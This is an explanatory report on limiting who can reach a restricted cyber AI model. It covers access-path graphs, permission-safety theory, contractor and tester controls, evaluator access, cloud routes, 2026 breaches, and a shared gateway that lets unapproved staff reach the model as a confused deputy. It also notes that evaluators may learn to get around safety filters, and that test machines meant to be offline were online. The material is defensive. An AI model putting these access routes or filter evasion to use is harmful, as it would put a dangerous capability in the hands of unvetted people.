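Even when every user is traceable, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to misuse their own login, and tracing them afterwards does not undo an attack. Keeping records on individuals also creates problems. Filtering users by nationality is hard to reconcile with data protection rules, according to heise, and some in the industry fear that citizenship checks will become standard. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may have no employer to vouch for them and no administrator to manage their account.

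## Mapping every access path to the model

An enterprise can record its accounts, keys and permissions as a graph (a set of points joined by arrows) and have a computer list everyone with a route to the model. It therefore does not need estimates like Lindner's for its own staff.

### Nodes and edges

The points, or nodes, are people, accounts, keys, programs and systems. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another if the first can use or take over the second without anyone else's agreement. Five kinds of edge cover most cases:

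- "Can log in as" runs from a person to an account.
- "Holds the key to" runs from a person or program, through a key, to the workspace it opens.
- "Can grant access to" runs from an administrator's account to a workspace.
- "Can reset the login of" runs from a help-desk worker to an account.
- "Forwards requests to" runs from a program or workspace to another system or to the model.

On this graph, an access path is a chain of edges that ends at the model.

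Graphs of this kind work at the scale of a very large company. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used data from eight and a half days in March 2007 to build a graph of an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges. More than 80% of the edges were memberships of security groups, so a map showing only permissions granted directly to individuals would have missed most of the edges.

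An edge between two nodes cannot represent a rule that requires two things at once, such as a password and a hardware key. The simplest solution is to draw the edge only for people who have both. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) instead uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can join three or more nodes, such as a group of users, a group of resources and the policy that connects them.

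### Searching backwards from the model

Once the graph exists, a short algorithm finds the reachable set:

1. Mark the model and put it on a to-do list.
2. Take a node off the list and look at every edge that points to it.
3. If the node at the other end of an edge has no mark yet, mark it and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Every marked principal can reach the model. The marks also keep the search from looping, for example when two administrators can reset each other's logins. The algorithm handles each node and each edge at most once, so its running time grows with the total number of nodes and edges. For a graph the size of Heat-ray's, that means under five million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

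Searching forwards would give the same answer but would need a separate search for each principal, and the organisation in the Heat-ray study had 91,563 accounts.

### Present and potential reach

Someone has present reach if they could send the model a prompt now. They have potential reach if they would first have to change something, such as a password or permission, and could do so alone. An enterprise can separate the two by running the search twice, first using only edges that already work and then adding those that require a change. Anyone who appears only in the second search has potential reach.

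Whether an administrator has present or potential reach depends on the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that account administrators in Claude Console automatically become administrators of every workspace, and that nobody can remove them from a workspace while they hold the account role. They therefore have present reach as soon as a workspace has the restricted programme. Before that, they have potential reach, because any account administrator can attach an approved programme to a workspace, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says.

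Present reach is the more urgent problem because the person can use it without changing anything. Using potential reach requires a change, which usually leaves a trace. For example, if a help-desk worker resets an analyst's password, the system can record the reset, and the analyst may notice that the old password no longer works.

Direct access may be more common than access through a chain of steps. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, searched a large financial institution's Amazon cloud permissions for principals who could reach chosen files or message queues. In 60% of the results, the principal could reach the target in one step. Some of these principals were supposed to have access, and the rest had it because of mistakes in the settings. Only two of the paths had five steps.

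### An invented bank

Suppose a bank gets approval for 20 security staff to use a restricted cyber model. It runs the model in one workspace and connects two programs to it. A pipeline automatically tests the bank's software, and a gateway run by an outside supplier passes requests to the model.

| Group | Path to the model | People | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved users | Log in to their own accounts, which belong to the workspace | 20 | Present |
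| Account administrators | Log in to their own accounts, which have rights in every workspace | 4 | Present |
| Outsourced help-desk staff | Reset the login of a user or administrator, then log in as that person | 6 | Potential |
| Developers | Read the pipeline's stored key and send requests with it | 12 | Present |
| Gateway supplier's staff | Send requests through the gateway, which holds the bank's credential | 8 | Present |

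The search starts at the model and follows the edges backward. It first reaches the workspace, then the accounts of the 20 users and four administrators, the pipeline's key and the gateway. The accounts lead back to their 24 owners and the six help-desk staff, the key to the 12 developers, and the gateway to the supplier's eight staff.

If nobody belongs to two groups, 50 people can reach the model, two and a half times as many as the bank named in its application. Of these, 44 have present reach and six have potential reach. The count excludes the pipeline and the gateway, which are also principals, because it covers only people.

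The help-desk figure is based on the assumption that a reset replaces every part of the login, including any hardware key. If the help desk could reset only passwords, and every account also needed a hardware key, the six would no longer be counted.

Suppose the bank decides that the pipeline doesn't need the model and that analysts can connect directly. It cancels the pipeline's key and the gateway's credential. The 12 developers and the supplier's eight staff lose their only paths, which leaves 30 people who can still reach the model: the approved users, the administrators and the help desk.

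The bank has to cancel the key, because deleting it from the pipeline's settings would not disable copies that developers had already made. The pipeline also has to stop using the model. If it switched to short-lived tokens instead, a developer who could edit the pipeline could still send prompts to the model through it.

If some people appeared in more than one row, the bank would have to count each person once instead of adding up the rows. For example, if three of the developers were also approved users, the total would be 47, and cancelling the key would end access for only nine people.

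### Cut points

The pipeline's key is a cut point, a place where one change closes many paths. The help desk's power to reset logins is another. Each of the six help desk staff can reset any of 24 accounts, which makes 144 paths. Taking one worker off the contract closes 24 of them. A rule that stops the help desk from resetting those accounts closes all 144 and leaves 24 people who can reach the model. The bank could have the four administrators, who can already reach the model, help analysts who get locked out.

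The workspace is also a cut point, but closing it would shut out the 20 approved users too. A useful cut removes access only for people who don't need the model.

In a large graph, software has to find where to cut. Dunagan and colleagues wanted to stop an intruder on one machine from using the logins of people signed in there to take over others. Before any changes, 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines would have let an intruder take over more than 1,000 others. One round of changes reduced that number to 453, largely by removing administrative rights from groups with thousands of members, and after ten rounds it was 41.

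Simpler rules did much worse. Removing rights from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 dangerous starting points. Allowing powerful accounts to log in to only one machine each left 776, and combining the two rules left 240. These figures come from one organisation's graph and do not count real attacks, but they are good evidence for examining the whole graph before choosing what to cut.

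The bank's problem is easier because it has one target. Shevrin and Margalit also looked for paths to one target at a time, and found that changing a single policy document usually closed most of them.

### Whether a computer can always find potential reach

One change can make another possible, and the search finds such a chain only if the graph includes every step as an edge. Shevrin and Margalit give an example with five steps. An administrator in one department is allowed to manage that department's roles (sets of permissions that people and programs can take on) but not the administrator's own role. An attacker who steals this administrator's login creates a new role, gives it broad permissions and starts acting under it. The attacker then deletes the rule protecting another department's classified files and reads the files. A reviewer who checked the original permissions one at a time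 could easily have approved them all.

The general problem, which researchers call the safety question, is whether any series of allowed changes to the current permissions can give someone a right they don't have. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if so, add or delete rights, rows or columns. The system is unsafe for a right if some series of commands can add that right to a cell that did not have it.

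Harrison and colleagues proved that the question of whether a particular right can leak is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach a given state. Permission commands can imitate any such machine, with each row standing for a square of the tape and rights standing for the symbols. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches the given state, so an algorithm that always predicted leaks correctly could also predict whether any Turing machine reaches that state, which is impossible.

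The proof relies on commands that keep creating new rows. Without them the question is decidable, but any method for the general problem would probably take exponential time.

The result has limited bearing on a particular bank because, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out, an algorithm may still exist for a given system or a whole class of systems. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model, in which finding the answer takes time proportional to the system's size.

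Take-grant also represents permissions as a graph, but it allows them to change only in fixed ways. Someone with the "take" right over an account can acquire any right the account has, much as a help-desk worker does by resetting its login. Someone with the "grant" right over an account can give it any right they hold. Users can also create new nodes and remove rights. These rules are simple enough that a graph twice as large takes only about twice as long to check, even though there is no limit on new nodes. But they also make the model crude, because it cannot limit which of their rights a person may pass on.

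Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes two fast tests. The first checks whether someone could get a right if everybody cooperated. The second checks whether they could "steal" it, meaning get it without any existing holder granting it to anyone. Theft is closer to the bank's worry, since its analysts presumably won't hand out access. It is still broader than potential reach, because the thief may have other helpers.

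Safety can also be decided efficiently in some more realistic systems. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners can share access to their own files. For one classic scheme of this kind, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the system's size.

They also correct advice from 1976 to delete trusted users from the table before looking for leaks. Someone else can still gain access through a trusted user who would never start a harmful change. If the bank left its 24 trusted staff and their accounts off the map, it would no longer show that the six help-desk workers can reach the model through those accounts.

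Cloud permissions are harder to analyse. Amazon's cloud supports more than 14,000 operations, and Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, derived 219 patterns from them by which a permission can pass from one entity to another. *CloudLens* (2024) shows that finding attack paths is NP-hard in its model of cloud permissions, so no known method is fast in every case. But real cases can be much easier than the worst case. Shevrin and Margalit's program, running on a laptop, found a planted two-step path across 80 cloud accounts in about six and a half minutes.

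Access paths are hard to map partly because cloud policies can forbid things as well as allow them, so a step that gives an attacker one permission may take away another. Even experts can make mistakes by assuming that permissions only accumulate. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li trace an error in one of the 1976 paper's proofs to such an assumption, although the error does not affect the main result.

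The bank can keep its search fast by drawing an edge for every power to change a permission and ignoring all deny rules. The search will then include some people who could not get in, but for a restricted model a few false alarms are better than a missed path, and staff can check those cases by hand.

### Gathering the data

Most of the links in the access map are already recorded in systems the bank runs or pays for. Its login system lists accounts, groups and the people who can reset passwords. Password stores and pipeline settings show who can read each key, and the gateway's settings show where it sends requests. The model provider's console lists the workspaces, members and keys.

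Anthropic's *Admin API* lets a customer's program collect much of the provider's part automatically, though not on the Team plan. It lists members, pending invitations, the people in each workspace and all the keys, but a careless query can miss some of them:

- Some keys do not belong to any one workspace and can be used in every workspace their owner can enter. They do not appear when the program asks for the keys of a particular workspace, so it has to request the full list.
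- An older type of key has no recorded owner and keeps working after the person who created it leaves. A former employee with a copy would still have present reach but would not be on any staff list.
- The accounts that programs use are visible only with a different administrative credential from the usual one.

A list of company-wide roles can also miss access paths. Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions* says that someone with the basic User role in the company account can be an administrator of a particular workspace. The list would show that person's User role but not their administrator access.

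Tools that report permissions one at a time do not show full access paths. CloudFox, a program for finding weak points in cloud accounts, identifies which roles trust which others but does not chain these trust relationships into longer paths, according to *SkyEye* (2025). The bank would have to load CloudFox's output into the graph and search for those paths itself.

The data also goes out of date. Dunagan and colleagues warn that their periodic scans could miss recent changes to groups and administrative rights. Since the search takes seconds, the bank can repeat it every night and whenever someone adds a key or an administrator. It should guard the results closely, because an intruder could use a complete map to find a path to the model.

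### Testing the map

A map of the rules can be correct even if the software does not enforce them. Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" if its rules allow no leak, and a real system "secure" only if it also implements those rules correctly. Testing is the practical way to check whether the software follows the rules.

The bank can first test the paths that should work by sending one harmless prompt along each kind. Claude's replies include a label identifying the workspace that handled the request, so the tester can check whether a key opens the workspace shown on the map. To test whether someone without access could gain it, the bank can create a dummy account in the approved workspace and ask a help-desk worker to try to reset its login and sign in. Shevrin and Margalit similarly replayed every path their program found as a script in a test environment.

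Testing requests that should fail is at least as important. A tester can request the restricted model using a valid key from another workspace. According to Anthropic, a request from the wrong workspace can return a 404 ("not found") error. If the request succeeds instead, the map is missing an edge or the provider is not enforcing its own rule. On the simplest account of the April incident, running this test with the contractor's credentials would have exposed the problem before the Discord group did.

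A failed request is weak evidence that other routes are closed. In Shevrin and Margalit's study, the program found no path in 42 of 141 searches, but it searched only up to ten steps, so longer paths could have existed. The backward search has no such limit, but it can only rule out paths made of recorded edges.

### Edges that nobody recorded

Some access paths are not recorded in any permission system. In April, the contractor reportedly let friends use the model, and no settings page would have listed them. An analyst also creates an unrecorded path by leaving a session open on a shared computer or pasting a key into a chat. A search of chats and shared files might find the key, but probably not the open session.

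Other edges lie inside firms whose systems the bank cannot inspect. It knows about the gateway supplier's eight staff only because the supplier named them. The help-desk company presumably has administrators who can reset its workers' logins. If there were three, the number of people who can reach the model would be 53 rather than 50. Those three could still reach it after the bank cancelled the key and the gateway.

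The bank can ask these firms for the missing edges, but it may not get complete answers. Until it has them, it can add a node labelled "unknown staff" for each firm, with an edge to whatever that firm controls. It can then report 50 known people, plus an unknown number at the help-desk company, the gateway supplier and the model's maker.

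## Vendor support, contractors and outside testers

An enterprise knows from its payroll when one of its own employees leaves, but it may not hear when someone at a vendor, staffing agency or testing firm leaves, even if that person can reach the model. Its agreements with those firms therefore have to cover what the firms must report as well as what their staff may do.

### Four routes

A vendor's support engineer enters the enterprise's systems briefly to fix a fault. A contractor works inside those systems for weeks or months, often alongside employees. An outsourced help desk resets logins for callers who can't log in. Outside testers attack the enterprise's systems to find weaknesses, sometimes with the model's help. Evaluators test the model itself, usually for its maker. The contractor in the April incident reportedly did evaluation work.

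On every access route, the outside firm learns first when one of its people leaves. The table lists typical answers to the other questions, though contracts vary.

| | Support engineer | Contractor | Outsourced help desk | Outside tester or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identity? | The vendor, unless the enterprise creates a temporary account | The enterprise | The help-desk firm, with rights in the enterprise's login system | The testing firm, or the model's maker for an evaluator |
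| Who approves a session? | The enterprise, each time | A manager, once, at the start | Often nobody beyond the worker who takes the call | The client or maker approves the project, and the firm picks the staff |
| Who keeps the log? | The vendor and the enterprise each have part of it | The enterprise | The firm logs the call, and the enterprise logs the reset | The testing firm and the model's maker |
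| Who may stand behind the firm? | The maker of its remote-support software | A second agency that found the worker | Another call centre that covers nights | Freelance testers and a cloud host |

The help desk is easy to overlook because its staff need no account with the model's maker. A stranger can also start an account reset by phoning and pretending to be an analyst. An enterprise can remove the problem by barring the help desk from resetting analysts' accounts, as the invented bank could do. One that can't do this could set its login system to require the analyst's manager to confirm each reset.

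### The Uber breach

In October 2026, an intruder needed only a supplier's valid credentials to steal driver's licence records from Uber. The supplier was an AI company, though the case did not involve a restricted model.

The intruder got in on 7 October, according to a filing in Iowa described in Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). According to Uber's notice of 10 November, reported in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), the supplier warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections with the supplier. Four days later, Uber's investigation found that the intruder had accessed personal information. The breach affected 149,346 people, and the stolen data included their home addresses, dates of birth and images of their licences.

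*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uber confirmed the supplier was Fireworks AI, which sells developers access to open AI models. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Record, adds that Uber had created the cloud storage for the supplier's work. Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, and that those credentials did not open any other Uber system.

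According to the notice, the intruder entered Uber's account with the provider, which sounds more like an account at Fireworks than storage that Uber ran. Each description could be true of a different part of the system. The difference matters because a company can usually monitor its own storage but may depend on the supplier to notice a strange login to the supplier's systems.

Limiting the credentials to one environment seems to have protected the rest of Uber, but not the records inside that environment. Stan notes that it is unclear why an AI supplier had driver's licence data at all. A vendor's login to a single workspace would be just as narrow, but if that workspace had a restricted cyber model, the login would give access to what the enterprise most needed to protect.

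Fireworks blamed the theft on a group that sells stolen access to AI models, though no group has claimed it. Such thieves would presumably be more interested in a supplier whose credentials opened a model that the public can't buy.

Fireworks disclosed a second October incident, in which intruders reached its development machines through a breach at a cloud provider. Its customers' security therefore depended partly on a company they may never have dealt with. An enterprise can ask each supplier to name the subcontractors that can enter the systems used for the enterprise's work, and to give notice before adding one. The enterprise will then know which connections to cut when it hears of a breach at a subcontractor, although this won't prevent the breach.

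### A well-controlled support session

The reports on Uber don't say whether the stolen credentials belonged to a person or a program. If a program needed the storage all day, the supplier's credential had to work all day. A support engineer doesn't need constant access, so their account can be disabled between visits.

Suppose the invented bank still uses its gateway, and one morning the gateway starts rejecting analysts' requests. A well-controlled repair would have five steps:

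1. **Request.** An analyst reports the fault to the supplier. The supplier replies with the name of the engineer who will fix it and the settings that the engineer needs to see.
2. **Approval.** The bank's duty manager checks the request and calls the supplier on a number already on file, in case an impostor sent the reply. The manager then approves that engineer for that job.
3. **Time limit.** The bank switches on an account in the engineer's own name for two hours. The account can change the gateway's settings but can't read its stored credential or send prompts.
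4. **Recording.** The engineer connects through a computer that the bank controls, which records the screen and every command. The engineer can't delete the recording, and a bank employee can watch and cut the connection.
5. **Automatic end.** After two hours, the system disables the account and closes the connection, even if the engineer hasn't finished. Bank staff then look for anything left behind, such as a new account or remote-access program.

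The third step protects the model most. Engineers often need to check that a repair has worked, and the obvious test is to send a prompt. If a bank analyst sends it, the engineer doesn't need access to the model. The limit on the engineer's access must also cover indirect routes, because an engineer who can redirect the gateway's traffic to another machine might capture the credential in transit. If the repair requires that ability, the bank should replace the credential afterwards.

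The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers remote repairs in Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5, its catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. Control MA-4, on nonlocal maintenance, requires an organisation to approve and monitor remote sessions, use strong authentication, keep records and close the connection when the work is done. Optional additions include approving each session individually and checking that the connection has closed. The bank's procedure is stricter than the basic control, which doesn't set a time limit or require screen recording.

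Even with this procedure, the engineer has two hours in which to do damage within the account's permissions. The recording would help the bank work out what happened, but only a person watching live could stop it. If the gateway breaks at 3 a.m. and the only approver is asleep, staff will also be tempted to leave the supplier's account on permanently and stop following the procedure. Having a second approver on a night rota reduces that risk but costs money.

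### A contractor's start, change of role and departure

Approving each session would be impractical for a contractor who logs in every day, so the bank has to control the account instead, from the contractor's first day to the last.

Suppose the bank hires a malware analyst through an agency for six months. Before the contractor starts, a bank employee agrees to be their sponsor and answer for their access. The bank checks the contractor's identity and provides a laptop and an account in the contractor's own name. The account expires every 30 days unless the sponsor renews it. The sponsor requests access to the model only when the contractor has a task that needs it, which may be weeks after they start.

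NIST's control PS-7, on external personnel, requires the bank to write down its security requirements for outside firms and check that they comply. Firms also have to report when anyone with access to the bank's systems leaves or changes job. NIST lets each organisation set the deadline. For people who can reach a restricted cyber model, a same-day deadline is reasonable, and the agency usually knows about these changes in advance.

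After three months, the contractor moves to a project writing security training for branch staff. The new manager requests access to the training system, but nobody has a reason to ask anyone to remove the old permissions. The contractor can now use both systems, and after a few more moves could have more access than any employee. Control PS-5 requires the organization to review, after a transfer, whether the person still needs their existing access. A simpler rule is to treat the move as a departure followed by a new start, so the contractor loses all existing access and the new manager has to request what the new job needs.

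Substitutes cause similar trouble. If the contractor takes two weeks off and the agency sends a colleague, the quickest solution is for the two to share a login, but then someone the bank hasn't checked would be using the model under the contractor's name. Creating a second account that expires after two weeks takes more effort, but it keeps the records accurate and lets the bank disable the substitute's access.

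When the contract ends, the bank first disables the account and then closes any open sessions, because some systems let a session continue after the login stops working. It removes the contractor from the model's workspace, withdraws any unused invitations, and cancels the keys the contractor created or could read. Someone then checks for scripts the contractor set to run automatically and collects the laptop. The basic requirement, set by control PS-4, is to disable a departing person's access within a fixed time and revoke their credentials.

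If the agency forgets to tell the bank that a contractor has left, the 30-day expiry will still close the account unless the sponsor renews it out of habit. If departures are spread evenly through the month, a forgotten account stays open for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A weekly expiry would cut the average to three and a half days, but a sponsor with 40 contractors would soon approve the renewals without reading them. The bank could use the weekly expiry only for the few contractors who can reach the model and keep the monthly one for the rest.

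### Why a testing firm applies in its own name

A bank that hires a firm to test its defences could add the firm's testers to its workspace as guests. Anthropic tells customers who use outside testers that the testing firm should itself apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

For Red Team Access, a firm must provide evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has recent client work. A firm then needs a second approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without it.

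Consider an invented firm with 12 testers and ten clients. If every client added every tester as a guest, the firm's staff would have 120 memberships in ten organisations. When a tester resigned, all ten clients would have to find out and remove that person. If each client had an independent 10% chance of failing to do so, the chance that at least one would leave the tester's access open would be about 65%. Under Anthropic's rule, the firm manages 12 memberships and removes the tester once, so the same failure rate leaves a 10% chance that access stays open. The firm also learns of the resignation before its clients do.

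The rule also means that Anthropic checks the company that employs the testers. When a bank applies for its in-house team, it submits evidence about itself, such as a certificate for its own security programme, which would not show whether the testing firm screens its staff or controls their laptops. Red Team Access requires background checks, company-domain accounts and devices that the organisation controls, so a guest with a personal laptop and another firm's email address would not qualify.

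Anthropic's limit on adding people outside the named team blocks many guests in the upper tiers, but it may be hard to enforce. In-house teams give their name, lead and approximate headcount when they apply, and Anthropic might not be able to tell from those details whether a member works for someone else.

Guest accounts do have advantages for the client. The bank could remove a guest the evening the test ended and read the guest's prompts. If the firm uses its own account, the bank can still shut the testers out of its network but has to rely on the firm for the prompts. The firm's account may also accumulate details of weaknesses at all ten clients, so one break-in could expose them all. Clients can reduce this risk by asking for a separate workspace for each client and a copy of the logs.

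Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews, and approval for client work takes about another week. A bank that needs a test this month may have to choose a firm that already has approval.

For a firm with several clients, Anthropic's rule is clearly better, mainly because one removal covers every client. The advantage is weaker for a contractor who spends a year on one bank's red team, using the bank's laptop and email address. The bank controls that person's access much as it would an employee's, and if the contractor applied through a separate firm, the bank could no longer end that access directly. Anthropic's rule doesn't define an "outside tester", so the bank should ask Anthropic before naming such a contractor as part of its team.

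### How much access evaluators need

Evaluators need different access because they are trying to find out what the model can do. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. An evaluator who can't switch off the refusals may not be able to tell whether it can, and could report that a dangerous model is safe.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators usually get too little access and too little time. For example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators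 inspect the model's full internal workings and retrain it. Deeper access can reveal abilities that prompting alone misses and makes the results more credible to governments and the public.

Deeper access also gives evaluators more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who study the safety filters may learn how to get around them, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several AI companies may also carry one company's secrets to another.

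For a restricted cyber model, these three depths of access are a poor measure of danger. The paper's black-box category includes prompting a model without refusals or filters, which is all someone needs to ask for working exploits. An evaluator who could inspect the internal data of a model with its safeguards on would have deeper access but might be able to do less harm. Makers should therefore decide separately who may see the internals and who may prompt without safeguards, and few evaluators are likely to need both.

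Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably control the risks. They list temporary accounts that switch off automatically, permissions limited to each person's role, records of everything an evaluator does, and interfaces that allow some study of a model's internals without handing over its weights. These measures are sensible, but they infer that the measures would work from their use in other industries and don't test them on evaluators. They also list non-disclosure agreements, which would deter a firm with a reputation to protect more than someone who wanted to show a new model to friends.

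There is a good case for deeper access if few people get it. If evaluators mistakenly find a model safe, its maker could release it to millions of people. A leak from one evaluator's account would expose the model to far fewer, provided the weights stayed with the maker. Giving evaluators more time need not add much risk either, because a maker could allow a month for the work but have each evaluator's account expire every few days unless the project's lead renewed it.

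An outside firm's test environment may be less isolated than the companies involved assume. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which it had told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines, provided by its partner Irregular, were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company noticed the problem until Anthropic searched its records in late July.

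Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped. In a simple version of this check, a tester tries to reach an outside server from each machine in the environment, by every method the machine supports, before anyone connects the model. All the attempts should fail, and the tester should repeat them whenever the partner rebuilds the environment.

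## Cloud platforms, integration partners and gateways

Many enterprises reach AI models through a cloud provider, a product they have bought or a gateway that all their staff share, instead of connecting directly to the company that makes the model. Each intermediary may replace the user's login with its own, so the model's maker may see only the last login in the chain.

Attackers used several of these routes in 2026. None of the attacks is reported to have exposed a restricted cyber model, but a restricted model on the same route would have had the same weaknesses.

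Suppose an analyst at the invented bank wants the model to take apart a malicious file. Anthropic can connect the request to the analyst's account if they log in to Claude Console, but it may not be able to if they use one of the other routes.

### A cloud platform's model service

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and storage, and they also offer their customers other companies' AI models. With this route, the analyst logs in to the bank's cloud account and sends the file from there. The provider's permission system checks whether the analyst may call the model and, if so, passes the request on.

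Anthropic approves the cloud account for its Cyber Verification Program, and the bank decides who can use that account. To link the account, an administrator enters its number on Anthropic's verification site and proves they have administrative rights by completing a setup step inside the account, such as running a command. After approval, the administrator turns on the tier for the account. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval.

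The setup step confirms who controls the account, but it doesn't check who uses it. If the bank linked an account in which 200 developers could call any model, all 200 might get Mythos with reduced safeguards. Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. The safest choice is therefore a new account that only the analysts can access.

A customer can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects, and can add one after approval without applying again. The bank should therefore check its list of linked accounts as often as its list of users.

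Anthropic's help page does not say whether cloud providers pass on the name of the person who sent a request. It describes a Claude Console counter for the limited upper-tier seats, but none for cloud accounts. Until its cloud provider says otherwise, the bank should assume that it can identify the analyst only from its own cloud logs.

On Amazon's model service, Bedrock, the name of an OpenAI model also shows its access tier. OpenAI lists a name containing "daybreak-blue" for Daybreak Blue and the name "gpt-5.6-cyber" for Daybreak Red. On OpenAI's own service, the customer names the model and requests the tier in a separate setting. Separate names make it easier for a cloud administrator to allow one tier and block the other, but a broad permission such as "all OpenAI models" would presumably include both.

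### Products built on the model

Now suppose the analyst uses an incident-response product that a software company built on the model. The product sends the file to the model's maker under the software company's credential, so the maker may not know that the bank is involved.

Anthropic avoids this on some outside platforms that run on Claude by letting customers apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves. The customer gets an enrolment link from the platform, signs in to Anthropic's verification site and confirms the connection between the two accounts. Anthropic then reviews the customer directly, though it still relies on the platform to keep that customer's requests separate from those of other customers.

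Otherwise the software company needs approval to serve customers, which Anthropic calls external use. Its rules divide such offerings by who can direct the model:

| Offering | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's own staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The product, in ways its maker has fixed | Results, but no raw model output | Open for Defense Access only |
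| Unconstrained product | The customer, for example by writing prompts | Any output the product shows | Not yet available |

Each service or product needs its own approval, and a named company officer has to sign off on it.

A small change can move a product from one category to another. Suppose a scanner takes a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, and the next version adds a box for "notes to the scanner". If the product passes those notes to the model, customers can now write prompts, which they couldn't do in the version Anthropic approved.

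OpenAI draws no such distinctions for ordinary Daybreak customers. It bans them from reselling access, forwarding outsiders' requests (which OpenAI calls proxying) and building the model into anything that outsiders use. Companies that want to serve their own customers need to join the separate Daybreak Partner Program.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a company use a restricted model internally while it serves customers with ordinary models, provided it keeps the two apart. With OpenAI, the company turns on Daybreak only for internal projects, and with Anthropic, it puts customers' requests in a workspace without the restricted programme. Neither allows the restricted programme in the default project or workspace, which is sensible because a new application could easily end up there if nobody chose a place for it. Anthropic's Team plan can't separate users, so a company on that plan has to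 wait for approval before serving customers from the same account.

### When the partner's own software has permission

Some integration partners have standing permission to access their customers' systems. A backup company, for instance, needs to read a customer's mail every night without waiting for someone to log in. The customer approves the company's application once, and the application then signs in with its own credentials.

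In October 2026, an attacker obtained such an application's credential from ConnectWise, which sells a backup service for Microsoft 365. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins at roughly 173 of ConnectWise's partners and customers. The application already had permission to read mail and files, so the attacker didn't need anyone's password or a way around multi-factor login.

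An enterprise that let an outside application use a restricted model would run the same risk. Hardware keys for its analysts wouldn't help, since the attacker wouldn't need to log in as an analyst. To stop the attacker, the enterprise would have to withdraw the application's permission, which it could do only once it knew about the theft.

Other partners store credentials that customers give them. Airbyte, which moves data between companies' systems, was attacked on 16 and 17 November. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) states that the attacker reached some of the credentials stored in Airbyte's cloud service. Airbyte took the service offline and replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that had narrower permissions. If a customer had stored a key to a restricted model in the service, that key would have been at the same risk.

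### The shared gateway and the confused deputy

A gateway like the bank's adds the company's credential to each request from staff before forwarding it. The company can then set budgets and keep all its logs in one place, and staff never need to handle the credential. But the maker receives every request under that same credential.

Suppose the bank's gateway serves its 20 approved analysts as well as 300 office staff, who are supposed to use ordinary models. It uses one credential for everyone, from the workspace that has Defense Access. An employee in the marketing department could then reach Mythos in four steps:

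1. The employee logs in to the gateway with their own account and changes the model name in a request to Mythos.
2. The gateway checks that the employee is allowed to use the gateway, which is true.
3. It adds the bank's credential and forwards the request to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's servers check that the credential belongs to a workspace with Defense Access, which is also true, and the model answers.

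This is an example of the *confused deputy problem*, in which a trusted program uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. The deputy here is the gateway, which had permission to use Mythos. The employee didn't, but nothing on the route checked the employee's permission for that model. On the bank's access map, the number of gateway users who can reach Mythos rises from 20 to 320.

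If the employee asked for malware, Anthropic might have to suspend the bank's whole workspace, because only the gateway's log would record who sent the request.

The easiest solution is for the gateway to keep its own list of approved people for each model. This works as long as the list is correct and no flaw in the gateway lets people bypass the check. A better solution is to give the analysts their own gateway or a direct login, and to have the shared gateway use a credential without Defense Access for everyone else. An intruder who takes over the shared gateway then doesn't gain Defense Access.

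The bank could also have the gateway exchange proof of each analyst's identity for a short-lived token in that analyst's name, so that the maker's server can decide whether to allow access. A short-lived token wouldn't be enough if it were in the gateway's own name. Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access on 15 December, but a gateway could still use its own short-lived token to give the marketing employee access.

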